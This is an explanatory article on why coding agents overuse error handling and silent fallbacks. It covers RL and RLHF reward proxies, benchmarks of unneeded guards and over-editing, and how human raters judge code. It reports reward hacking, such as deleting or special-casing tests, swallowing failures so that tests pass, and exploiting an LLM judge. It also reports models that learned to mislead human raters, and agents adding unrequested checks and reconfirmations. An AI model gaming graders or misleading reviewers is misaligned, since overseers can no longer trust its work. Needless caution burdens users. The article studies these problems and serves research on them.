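# Reward preferences for coding agents: why models over-use error handling and similar patterns, and how labs correct them

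## Exceptions in code, and how coding models are trained

Coding models are large language models (LLMs) that write and edit software. Their developers finish training them with reinforcement learning (RL), which tries to increase a number called a reward. Nobody can compute code quality directly, so each reward is only a proxy for it, and a model can increase its reward in ways its developer never wanted. The best-known suspected case concerns error handling. On 9 October 2025, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that LLMs were "mortally terrified of exceptions", which are signals that an operation has failed. He blamed RL and jokingly asked people to sign a petition for better rewards.

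Karpathy's post is a complaint from experience and contains no evidence about the cause. He began by saying that he did not know what the labs do during RL. He included a joke function that divides a by b after many checks and then reports success "without known trauma", but developers who replied recognized the habit. One described recent models that catch an unexpected value and replace it with a fake one, so that the function can never fail.

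Later that month, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy suggested another possible cause. He had spent a little over a month on nanochat, a project of about 8,000 lines that builds a small ChatGPT-like chatbot from start to finish. The coding agents he tried (models that edit files and run commands on their own over many steps) kept adding error handling suited to a large commercial product, although he was content to let his code rely on certain assumptions. He thought they misread his code because they had memorized too much of how people on the Internet usually write such things. Both explanations may be true, but a habit that comes from imitation calls for better examples, while one that comes from RL calls for a better reward.

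### What an exception does

A program is a list of instructions, which programmers group into named functions that other parts of the program can call to get a result. Sometimes the computer cannot carry out an instruction, such as one to divide by zero or open a file that does not exist. In the programming language Python, this raises an exception. OpenMV's *Handling errors* explains that the current call then stops and Python searches the surrounding code for a handler, which is code that responds to the exception. If there is no handler, the program ends with an error message, which is how most exceptions end according to *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial.

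Programmers write a handler using a construct called try/except in Python and try/catch in most other languages. The code under "try" runs first. If it raises an exception of the type specified on the "except" line, the code under "except" runs instead and the program continues.

Suppose a shop's website needs to know how many units of a product the warehouse holds. The shortest version of the function contains no error handling at all:

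```python
def units_in_stock(product):
    reply = ask_warehouse(product)
    return reply["units"]
```

The function sends a request to the warehouse's computer and returns the "units" entry from the reply. It is called fail-fast code because it raises an exception if the network is down or the reply has no such entry. Unless another part of the program catches the exception, the program stops with a message that points to the line at fault.

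Networks do go down, often for a few seconds, so a programmer might write this instead:

```python
def units_in_stock(product):
    try:
        reply = ask_warehouse(product)
    except ConnectionError:
        time.sleep(5)
        reply = ask_warehouse(product)
    return reply["units"]
```

The catch handles only a lost connection, by waiting five seconds and retrying the request. If the second attempt also fails, the exception goes to the caller. A reply without "units" still stops the program.

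The third version is a silent fallback, code that answers a failure with a substitute result so that the caller cannot tell anything went wrong:

```python
def units_in_stock(product):
    try:
        reply = ask_warehouse(product)
        return reply["units"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Here "Exception" covers almost every kind of failure. If someone at the warehouse renames "units" to "quantity", the other two versions break on the next request and somebody fixes them. This version reports 0 for every product, and the website marks the whole shop as sold out. Because 0 is also a valid stock count, nothing in the program shows whether a product is sold out or the function failed.

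Programmers argued about this long before language models wrote code. Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, compared two versions of a function that reads the maximum number of connections from a settings file. If the setting is missing, one returns 10 and the other raises an exception. When a developer mistypes the setting's name, the version that returns 10 seems to work until customers meet mysterious slowdowns, which Shore estimated could take days to trace. The other version stops the program at once, and the repair takes 30 seconds. These times are illustrative, not measured, but a fallback does move the symptom away from its cause. Microsoft's *catch considered harmful* gives a second argument for letting a failure through, using an example of code that stops halfway through a pair of changes. If nothing catches the exception, the program ends before any later instruction can rely on the half-changed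 data.

### When a catch is right

Error handling still has legitimate uses. CodeProject's *Python Try...Except* gives two everyday examples. A program that reads a value from a user can ask again after a bad entry, and one that depends on a database can alert someone when the connection drops. Careful programming cannot prevent either failure, because both come from outside the program. Duffy's *If you're going to fail do it fast* (2014) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that exceptions belong in roughly a tenth of situations, those where code handles input, output or data, or where it can simply start over. Most of the other failures he had in mind were programming mistakes, which he wanted to surface as early as possible.

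In Microsoft's *Vexing exceptions*, Eric Lippert, then a developer of the C# language, had divided exceptions more finely, into four kinds. He left fatal exceptions, such as running out of memory, alone because no handler can repair them. "Boneheaded" exceptions come from mistakes in the program, which the programmer should fix. Vexing exceptions occur when a badly designed function raises an exception over something ordinary, such as a mistyped number. Exogenous exceptions come from outside the program, for instance when a file is deleted just before the program reads it. Programs should catch the last two kinds. Internal code whose guarantees hold produces neither, so it usually doesn't need to catch exceptions.

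A public-facing service shouldn't crash in front of customers, but the code inside it can still fail fast. Shore recommended a single handler at the outer edge of the program that records the failure, alerts a person and moves on to the next job. This is better than putting a catch around everything. Enterprise Craftsmanship's *Fail Fast principle* notes that people often justify doing so by saying it makes the software feel more stable to users. Shore warned against catch-all handlers elsewhere in the program because they stop exceptions from reaching the one at the edge.

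Even returning 0 can be right. A teaching example from Simpson College, *Exceptions*, sets a game's high score to 0 before it tries to read the saved score from a file. Before anyone has played, there is no file, and 0 is the correct high score. OpenMV's tutorial uses nearly the same pattern to turn unreadable input into 0, which is harmless or disastrous depending on what the number is for. The right handling in Shore's own example also depends on how the file is used. When a reader questioned the example, he replied in *Fail Fast and User Interaction* that he had pictured a settings file that only developers touch. If users edit the file, he would add a tool that checks it and reports all the problems together, and keep the fail-fast checks as a safeguard.

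So whether a developer wants a try/except depends on its context: who edits the file, whether the network can fail, and what the caller does with the number. A rule about the construct alone can't capture this. Penalising every try/except would discourage the stock function that waits out a network fault, and rewarding every one would encourage the function that makes up zeros. A ban on broad catches works better, but it would also forbid Shore's handler at the program's edge.

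*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents add unneeded guards, meaning checks, catches or fallbacks against failures that the available evidence rules out or assigns to someone else. The benchmark has 200 pairs of tasks in real software projects, and the two tasks in each pair differ by one fact. For example, one task may show that the project's type system (the automatic check on what kind of value each piece of code accepts) already excludes invalid input, which makes a further check pointless. The other task removes that assurance, so the check becomes defensible. The fact describes the project but never tells the agent what to do, so the agent has to work out whether a guard is needed. Depending on the model, agents added at least one unneeded guard in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, even though they had been given the fact that made it unnecessary.

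### How training shapes a coding model

At the start of 2025, the large labs all trained models in much the same way, using pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback (Karpathy, 2025, *2025 LLM Year in Review*). During that year, they added a further stage of RL with automatic checks.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, including public code. Nothing in this stage separates good code from bad, so patterns that are common in that code, including in tutorials, become common in the model's output. Many labs then add a stage that Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls mid-training, which continues the same process on more specialised material.

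In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate their style. Karpathy told Patel how surprised he was that a little of this training turns a text predictor into an assistant while keeping its knowledge from pretraining. So a model's style is easy to change. If the example answers wrap every network call in an error handler, the model will probably do the same, even without a reward for doing so.

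In RL, by contrast, the model makes many attempts at a task, perhaps hundreds. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which can be a test suite or another model, scores every rollout, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. RL's main attraction is that the model can find solutions that no human example contains. But the score is usually one number for the whole attempt. Karpathy pointed out that when the score is high, training reinforces every step, including wrong turns. It therefore also reinforces any needless guards in a successful rollout. Over many rollouts this effect should roughly cancel out, because failed attempts contain needless guards too. Training steadily encourages the habit only if guards appear more often in high-scoring attempts, which depends on the grader.

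In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and then scores far more new outputs than people could. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it predicts what looks good to people, whether or not the answer solves the problem, and said that the model in training soon learns to exploit it. For code, this kind of reward can reflect clarity and fit with the request, which tests don't measure, but it depends on what people notice while reading. A rater comparing two versions of the stock function can easily spot a catch, but doesn't see how either version behaves when the warehouse goes offline.

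Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with an automatic check. For a maths problem, the check compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it usually runs a test suite. In an extract in Willison (2025), Karpathy says that training models this way, on maths and code puzzles among other things, led them to develop, without demonstrations, problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning. Confident prose cannot raise a test suite's score, which is an advantage over a reward model, but the score depends only on the situations that the tests set up. If the pretend warehouse in the test always responds, all three versions of the stock function pass. If it sometimes fails and the test checks only that the function returns a number, the version that returns 0 passes and the fail-fast version crashes. Some programmers suspect that rewards of this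 kind teach models to swallow exceptions.

Developers can also have a language model grade programs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric can cover things that tests miss, such as "no substitute values after a failed request", and the grader can check the whole program for them. But the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In Patel's interview, Karpathy described an RL run on maths problems in which the reward from an LLM judge suddenly rose to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full marks. He said that developers can train the judge to treat that string as a wrong answer, but that it will still give high scores to other wrong answers. He estimated that such training is safe for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for hundreds, though he granted that repeated corrections would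 probably make the judge's remaining mistakes harder to find.

A company whose tool suggests code can also base a reward on whether programmers accept a suggestion, keep it, undo it or complain. Unlike test suites, this feedback comes from real projects with real stakes. But it favours code that fails late over code that fails early. A crash in the first minute may well lead the programmer to reject the code, whereas programmers might not notice a false zero until weeks later, when nobody connects it with the suggestion.

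### What counts as a mis-specified preference

A mis-specified preference is a reward that ranks outputs differently from how the developer intended. For two programs x and y written for the same task, let V be the value the developer would put on each after a full inspection, and R the reward each receives. The reward is mis-specified for this pair if V(x) > V(y) but R(x) ≤ R(y).

When a test suite gives full marks to both the careful stock function and the one that invents zeros, training doesn't push the model towards inventing zeros, and the model keeps whatever habit it learned from pretraining and imitation. But if the worse program scores higher, training pushes the model towards it, and a pattern that began as a rare accident can become the default.

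A bug in the grader is different from a mis-specified preference. If a test runner mistakenly records crashes as passes, it isn't doing what its author intended, and someone can correct the faulty line. A preference can be mis-specified even when the grader works exactly as planned, because the plan left something out.

Lack of skill can produce the same code. A model may return 0 because it cannot identify the ways a network request can fail, or write code that recovers from them. A developer can check by asking the same model for a version that stops on errors. If the result is good, the model had the skill and its default has another cause, but the check does not show whether that cause was a reward or the public code in pretraining.

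Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure. Its crudest form is tampering, as when an agent deletes a failing test or writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The strings of "dhdhdhdh" were also reward hacking, and they required no scheming, since training strengthened whatever happened to score. A silent fallback is reward hacking when it makes a failing program pass. In a program that would have passed anyway, the same fallback earns no extra reward and so is not reward hacking, but a model that learned the pattern where it raised the reward may keep using it where it does not.

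## How often coding agents add unneeded protection, and what it costs

ParanoiaEval, Luo and colleagues' benchmark of paired tasks that differ in one fact, comes closest to directly measuring how often coding agents add unneeded protection. Karpathy's complaint doesn't show how common the habit is, and neither would a count of try/except blocks, because whether a block is needed depends on the project.

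### How the benchmark identifies an unneeded guard

Luo and colleagues drew the benchmark's situations from 18,922 logged sessions in which developers used coding agents for everyday work. Several models searched the logs for signs of excessive caution and found 6,078 candidates. Two experts read them all, kept the 5,574 on which they agreed, and grouped these into 44 recurring situations. These counts don't show how often agents are overly cautious in everyday use, because one session can contain many tasks.

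The experts sorted the situations by why protection is unnecessary, using four categories from risk management. In "avoidance" tasks, the project rules out the failure. In "transfer" tasks, somebody or something else already deals with it, such as a service that tests every change automatically. In "mitigation" tasks, the user has said how much checking is enough, and in "acceptance" tasks, the user has decided to live with the risk. Each of 50 open-source projects supplied one pair of tasks in every category.

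One avoidance pair asks the agent to replace an old way of counting the 1s in a binary number with Python's newer `bit_count()` method, in two places. An overcautious agent might write this:

```python
try:
    count = bitmap.bit_count()
except AttributeError:
    count = bin(bitmap).count("1")
```

If the method doesn't exist, Python raises an AttributeError and the code falls back on the old expression. In one version of the task, the project requires Python 3.10 or later, which always has the method, so the fallback is unneeded. In the other version, the fallback is defensible because a note in the file explains that a separate tool, still built for Python 3.8, uses a copy of this code.

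The violation rate is the share of runs in which an agent guards against the failure even though the deciding fact is present. A low rate may only mean that the agent rarely guards against anything, so a second measure, evidence responsiveness, compares it with the rate when the fact is absent:

evidence responsiveness = 1 − (rate with the fact ÷ rate without the fact)

An agent that adds a guard in 40% of runs without the fact and 10% of runs with it has a responsiveness of 75%. Responsiveness is zero if the fact makes no difference, and negative if the agent adds guards more often when the fact is present.

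An automatic test can show that the agent finished the task, but not that a guard was unneeded. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made that judgment. It read the record of every run, along with a card stating the deciding fact and the least work that would do the job, and four examples labelled by people. Its verdicts matched those of two experts on 96.5% of 200 other runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93.

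The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under test, so it might have been lenient with itself or with other OpenAI models. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5, also under test, judged 3,200 of the runs again. For every model, the violation rate it found was within 2.5 percentage points of the first judge's, and there was no significant evidence that the gap depended on which model had done the work.

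### What the agents did

Luo and colleagues tested four Anthropic models in Claude Code and four OpenAI models in Codex, the two companies' own coding tools. Each model attempted both versions of every task three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Tasks completed | Violation rate, all tasks | Violation rate, avoidance tasks | Evidence responsiveness, avoidance tasks |
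|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8 | 58.7 | 48.7 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8 | 19.2 | 30.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 42.7 | 12.1 |

Across all eight models, the agents added the protection in 48.4% of runs without the deciding fact and in 24.2% of runs with it. Of the runs with a violation, 92.7% still passed the task's automatic test, so a developer who looked only at test results would have missed nearly all of them.

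The overall rates, including Opus 5's 58.7%, cover much more than error handling such as needless try/catch blocks. In one mitigation task, the user says that running a single test file is enough, and an agent that runs others commits a violation. In an acceptance task, asking the user to reconfirm a version number they have called final counts as a violation, as does backing up files that the project can regenerate in other work. One transfer task asks the agent to narrow a catch that hides real errors, but the violation is running the project's full set of checks, which an automatic service already runs on every proposed change.

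The avoidance tasks come closest to that. Of the 50, 28 concern guards in the code itself. Eleven of these involve values that the project's own code already guarantees, and six involve properties guaranteed by a type or similar formal description. Another seven use data that the project itself produces, where the typical violation is a broad catch or a silent default. The last four resemble the `bit_count()` example. The other 22 tasks concern unneeded additions such as backups and locks. Luo and colleagues published no separate result for the 28 tasks about guards.

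On avoidance tasks, agents guarded against a failure in 39.2% of runs when it could happen and in 30.2% when it could not. Haiku 4.5 guarded against it equally often in both cases. The average rate of excess checking fell from 78.5% to 26.4% when the user stated how much checking was enough.

Agents may add guards by reflex, with little attention to whether the failure is possible, or they may miss the facts that show a guard is unneeded. In avoidance tasks those facts are mostly in the project's files, while in mitigation and acceptance tasks they are in the user's instruction, where an agent can hardly miss them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference in results between the tasks. Their transfer tasks make this explanation more plausible, because the facts there are also mostly in the files and the rate barely moved, from 21.8% to 20.9%. The published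 rates do not separate agents that missed the fact, which need to read the project better, from agents that took it in and added a guard anyway, which have a different fault.

Stronger models were not less prone to violations. Across the eight models, task completion and violations had a rank correlation of 0.55, which suggests that stronger models commit more violations, but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.17). Luo and colleagues suggest that models may carry thorough, self-checking behaviour past the point where it helps, but they did not vary how any model was trained, so their results cannot establish the cause.

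### What developers thought of the extra work

To measure the effect of unneeded protection, Luo and colleagues asked 20 professional developers, each with at least five years' experience, to rate 800 of the runs. Every run had completed its task with the deciding fact present, and half contained unneeded protection. Two developers rated each run on a five-point scale without knowing which model had produced it or what the judge had decided. They were asked to consider how easy the code would be to maintain, how many corrections it would need, and how long the run took.

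Runs with unneeded protection scored 2.58 on average, compared with 3.85 for the others. The developers would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of the runs with unneeded protection and 78% of the others. For avoidance tasks alone, the scores were 2.72 and 3.82, and the acceptance rates were 45% and 78%. Across all four kinds of task, one or two superfluous lines or one small extra check lowered the score to 3.05, while larger additions, such as fallbacks and guards of several lines, lowered it to 2.20.

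Runs with unneeded protection may also be worse in other ways, so the protection may not explain the whole gap. The comparison runs came from the same tasks where possible, which reduces this problem. A bigger concern is that the developers read the fact that made the protection unneeded before they gave their rating, for example that the project would never run on an old version of Python. A reviewer who didn't know this might think the fallback was good work.

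### Small bugs and large repairs

A second way to measure the habit is to give a model a bug with a known small fix and see how much else it changes. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small faults into each of 400 short, working Python functions. Half of the faults could be fixed by changing a single token (a name, number, operator or other basic unit of code), and no fix touched more than two lines. They define over-editing as repairing the function but changing more than the bug required.

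Their main measure uses edit distance, the number of tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another. They divide it by the length of the longer program to get d. If C is the faulty function, G the minimal repair and M the model's repair, then

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

An excess of zero means that the model changed no more than it had to. Across 50 combinations of leading models and settings, the average excess among working repairs was 0.195, so a typical repair made changes unrelated to the bug in roughly a fifth of the function. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs without knowing their source. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases.

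Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models a function with an error in one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks, conversions between number types and code to skip missing values. Both this version and the one-line fix passed all five of the task's tests. Among the models whose repairs always passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require the longer repair.

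Over-editing includes rewrites that have nothing to do with errors, so a breakdown of the 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5 gives better evidence of needless guards. The model added broad validation, checks or fallbacks in 64.2% of these repairs and solved the task from scratch instead of patching the code in 63.2%. A repair could do both. In 3.2%, the model added a backup resource or fixed stand-in data. Language models devised and applied these categories, and although five other models applied them consistently, they could all make the same mistakes. The 64.2% also covers only the most excessive repairs. The share among all repairs must be lower, because those close to the minimum almost never received any of the labels.

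These guards also differ slightly from the ones Luo and colleagues counted. Zhu and colleagues show only that the bug and its tests did not call for a guard, not that the failure was impossible. Some of the added checks might be sensible in a function that receives untrusted data. But in a bug fix, the reviewer still has to read 60 lines instead of one, and any of those lines can change behaviour that the tests don't cover.

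Models added the most unneeded protection when fixing bugs in list slicing, where the code takes part of a list. The average excess was 0.353, even though models repaired 87.4% of these bugs, the highest rate for any bug type highlighted in the paper. Zhu and colleagues think that such a bug can look like a missing safety check, so the model treats the whole function as unreliable. Increasing model size did not solve the problem. Within one family of open models, the excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 0.127 in the one with 32 billion. Extra reasoning before the answer did not reliably help either.

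Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the models' average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that worked by 2.3 percentage points. Much of the over-editing is therefore a default rather than a lack of skill. Ke, Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem of repairs that overwrite correct code in *QiMeng-PRepair*. Both groups also trained models with rewards for smaller edits.

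### Code that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent builds on its own earlier code, which a single repair does not show. It contains 36 programming problems, with 196 steps in total. In the first step of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. In each later step, it receives a new requirement and its existing code, but no memory of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses how to structure the code and then has to build on that structure.

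They tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. In one typical fragment, the code checks for an empty list on every pass through a loop. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few tangled functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function and grows with every added branch. Each function gets a weight:

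weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with complexity above 10. Needless checks can raise both measures because every check adds a branch, but ordinary untidy programming raises them too.

Across 15 models, erosion increased during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The function handled seven command options with near-identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared code into a separate function.

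Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects using their public histories. The agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 for the open-source projects. Erosion rose in 53% of the open-source projects, so people also let code decay, but less often and more slowly than the agents did. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the agents were building new programs and were told only to solve the problem, while the open-source projects range from hobby code to large frameworks that many people maintain.

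Duplication grew by 96% over the course of the problems, while the density of the 137 wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%, so almost all the extra verbosity came from copying. If needless checks are among those patterns, these figures suggest that the agents wrote them from the start and kept writing them at about the same rate.

A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid made the code better from the first step. GPT-5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. Unlike the request to preserve existing code, this prompt had a drawback. The share of steps at which GPT-5.5's program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the code still got worse from step to step.

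### Checks that are missing

As the agents' programs grew longer and more tangled in Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, they became worse at handling the failures described in their specifications. The pass rate on tests of how a program responds when something goes wrong fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, while the pass rate on hidden tests of ordinary functions fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%.

CodeRabbit's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), published on Stack Overflow's blog, appears to contradict this. It states that AI-generated pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions". A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, usually reviewed by others before it goes in. Taken at face value, the statement would be good evidence that models overuse error handling.

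The article almost certainly has the finding backwards. CodeRabbit, which sells a code review tool, sponsored the article and based it on its own study. The company's summary of that study, *Our new report* (2025), says gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI-written pull requests, which often left out checks for null (an empty value where the code expects a real one) and other safeguards. CodeRabbit also advised teams to prompt their models for more guardrails where needed. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, a trade-press account of the study, likewise reports that these gaps nearly doubled. The disputed sentence also appears in a list of problems with AI-written code, where extra checking would be out of place. The article misreports the study's 470 pull requests as 470 projects, so this would not be its only mistake.

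The study therefore counted missing checks, and the article is not evidence of needless ones, which none of the ten findings in its summary count. The figure for missing checks is also uncertain. CodeRabbit compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI involvement with 150 that showed none, and it concedes that some of the second group may have involved AI as well. It counted problems per pull request rather than per line, so if the AI-written changes were longer, they had more room for problems. Problems of every kind were about 1.7 times as common in the AI group, so error handling was only slightly worse than the rest. CodeRabbit also sorted the problems by its own scheme and sells a product meant to address them.

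The same function can have both too many guards and too few. A model might check that the product's name isn't empty, although every caller guarantees it, but fail to handle the case where the warehouse's computer never responds. Luo and colleagues measured only the first kind of mistake. Their automatic test is the same in both versions of a task and never requires the guard, so an agent that never added guards would have a violation rate of zero. They note that Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in the table mainly because it rarely adds guards. It added the protection in only 30.0% of runs where the deciding fact was absent. Nobody measured whether it also left out guards that a careful developer would have wanted in those runs.

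Tests often miss the error handling that coding agents add to real projects. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) checked which changed lines were run by tests in 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Error-handling code, such as try and catch blocks, was the most consistently neglected, with up to 86.0% of it untested in Java and 81.0% in Python. The Java figure stands out more because the projects' existing tests missed only 38.5% of all the lines agents changed in Java, compared with 73% in Python. Moran did not assess whether the code needed the handlers. But an untested handler could return a false zero instead of recovering, and nobody would know until a user encountered the failure.

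## Human comparisons of code and the pull of visible features

If people who compare programs tend to pick the one that looks safer, a model trained on their choices will learn to write code that looks safe. That could explain some of coding agents' needless error handling. There is good evidence for several steps of this explanation, but much less for the claim that raters like error handling.

### From a choice to a reward

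Suppose a developer wants a model to write better functions for tasks like stock counting. The model writes two versions, A and B, and a rater reads both and records which is better. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that collects comparisons like this. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for A, for B, for a tie or for "both bad". They can optionally rate qualities such as correctness and maintainability. The vote itself doesn't record a reason, so votes for A look the same whether visitors chose it for its correctness or for its neat comments.

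Developers then use many such choices to train the reward model, which gives every program a score r. The scores should fit this formula as closely as possible:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two programs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A 1-point lead raises a program's chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and Zhuo and colleagues use it to rank whole language models from their visitors' votes. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Conversely, if raters choose A with probability p, the gap between the two scores is the log-odds of p, ln(p / (1 − p)).

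Finally, the developer uses these scores as the reward for training the coding model. Raters normally see few or none of the programs it writes, so the reward model's estimate of their preferences replaces their direct judgment. That estimate can depend on features no rater noticed. If the programs people preferred for other reasons also contained more try/except blocks, the reward model can give programs a higher score just for including them.

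### What a rater can see

Careful comparison of code is slow. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, had 18 software developers compare pairs of short programs, with three developers per pair. Each developer took an average of 7.8 minutes per pair. Even at California's minimum wage, three judgements on one pair cost about $6.10, so 100,000 pairs would cost about $610,000. This expense is a strong reason to hurry raters or use volunteers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that much crowdsourced feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend a minute on a judgement.

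Running the programs would help, but Liu and colleagues point out that this often requires particular hardware or exact versions of other software. And a rater who runs the stock function learns nothing about its error handling unless they make the connection fail on purpose.

Raters are left to judge the code by its visible features, including comments, length, formatting, apparent thoroughness and error handling. These are reasonable to consider, since careful programmers do write comments and handle errors. But a try/except block is unusually easy to spot, and its absence is easy to mistake for an oversight. A rater can imagine a lost connection within seconds, but establishing that a failure is impossible requires knowing what the rest of the project guarantees, which two code samples side by side seldom show. Hurried raters will therefore probably prefer the version with error handling,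 although this is inferred from how rating works and has not been measured here.

Reviewers sometimes overlook faults in the code they are reading. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants reviewed code and could leave comments on it. Some left none even where the researchers had planted bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one. As the title indicates, the author's seniority, which isn't a property of the code, also swayed the reviews.

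### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that raters choose a guarded program over an unguarded one 70% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the reward model gives a guard a bonus of 0.85 points. Suppose also that raters choose correct code over subtly wrong code 60% of the time, all else equal. By the same calculation, correctness gets a bonus of 0.41 points.

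Now a rater compares a guarded program that is subtly wrong with an unguarded one that is correct. If the two bonuses add up, the wrong program leads by 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 points, and raters would choose it about σ(0.44) = 61% of the time. The preference is mis-specified for this pair, even though the reward model accurately reproduces its raters' choices.

The calculation depends on a guard being worth 0.85 points to every rater in every program, which might not be true. Perhaps 20% of raters spot the bug and always choose the correct program, while the other 80% notice no difference and guess. That would also produce the 60% figure. But in the mixed comparison, the guard would sway only the 80% who missed the bug, so the guarded wrong program would win 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. If more than about 29% of raters spotted the bug, the correct program would win more often. If instead the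 bug makes the program crash and the guard swallows the crash, fewer raters will discover the bug, and the wrong program will win more than 61% of the time.

RL can turn a modest tendency among raters into a strong habit in the coding model, because the model can write programs other than the two that the rater saw. It can gain 0.85 points by adding a guard to almost any program, even a correct one, but to gain the 0.41 points for correctness it has to find a subtle bug.

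### How well raters judge code

How much correctness counts depends on the raters. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the majority of three developers picked the correct program in 84.9% of 660 pairs, where the wrong program had failed a test. The best language model tested picked it in 68.9%. If raters as accurate as the developers also had the invented 70% preference for guards, they would pick the guarded wrong program only 29% of the time. The 84.9% is a generous estimate for ordinary raters, since it comes from majority votes about short, self-contained functions by people who spent several minutes on each.

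The developers did worse on qualities that are harder to see. They identified the faster program in 74.9% of pairs and scored 59.7% on picking the more secure one. The security score is low mainly because they judged 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and each tie counted as half a correct answer. They never reported low confidence, and they were more often "very" confident about security than about speed, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. How a program behaves when a network fails is also hard to judge by reading the code. If raters have as much trouble with that as with security, a visible feature can easily decide the vote.

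Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained to pass the checks that raters make. They lacked enough human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater instead. In a pilot study, human raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests to judge each program. The simulated rater therefore gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human raters, compared with 0.63 between human raters.

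Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs that a small coding model had written before and after training on this reward. They had 10 minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, although the model's correctness had barely improved. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after, the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the rise. With ten judges, the increase in their overall error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

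The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. The reward in this experiment came from two tests, so readability never affected it, and the result is only weak evidence against the idea that training towards human approval produces neat, well-commented code. The result supports the more general point that a model can learn to satisfy a rater's method of checking without doing the task better, but it provides little evidence about comments or formatting.

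### Running the code first

Zhuo and colleagues built a website so that people could judge programs by using them. The site runs two programs and displays them at the same time, so a faster answer gains no advantage. Visitors can click through the results and edit the code. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations over five months. After discarding conversations with only one exchange or no running code, the researchers had 4,731 votes.

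They then asked language models to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then from the code with its output or screenshots. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.7% to 62.3%. Most of the other models improved too, though one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. So people's votes depended partly on things that were not obvious from the source code alone. The experiment did not measure whether the same people would have voted differently without running the programs, which matters more for training.

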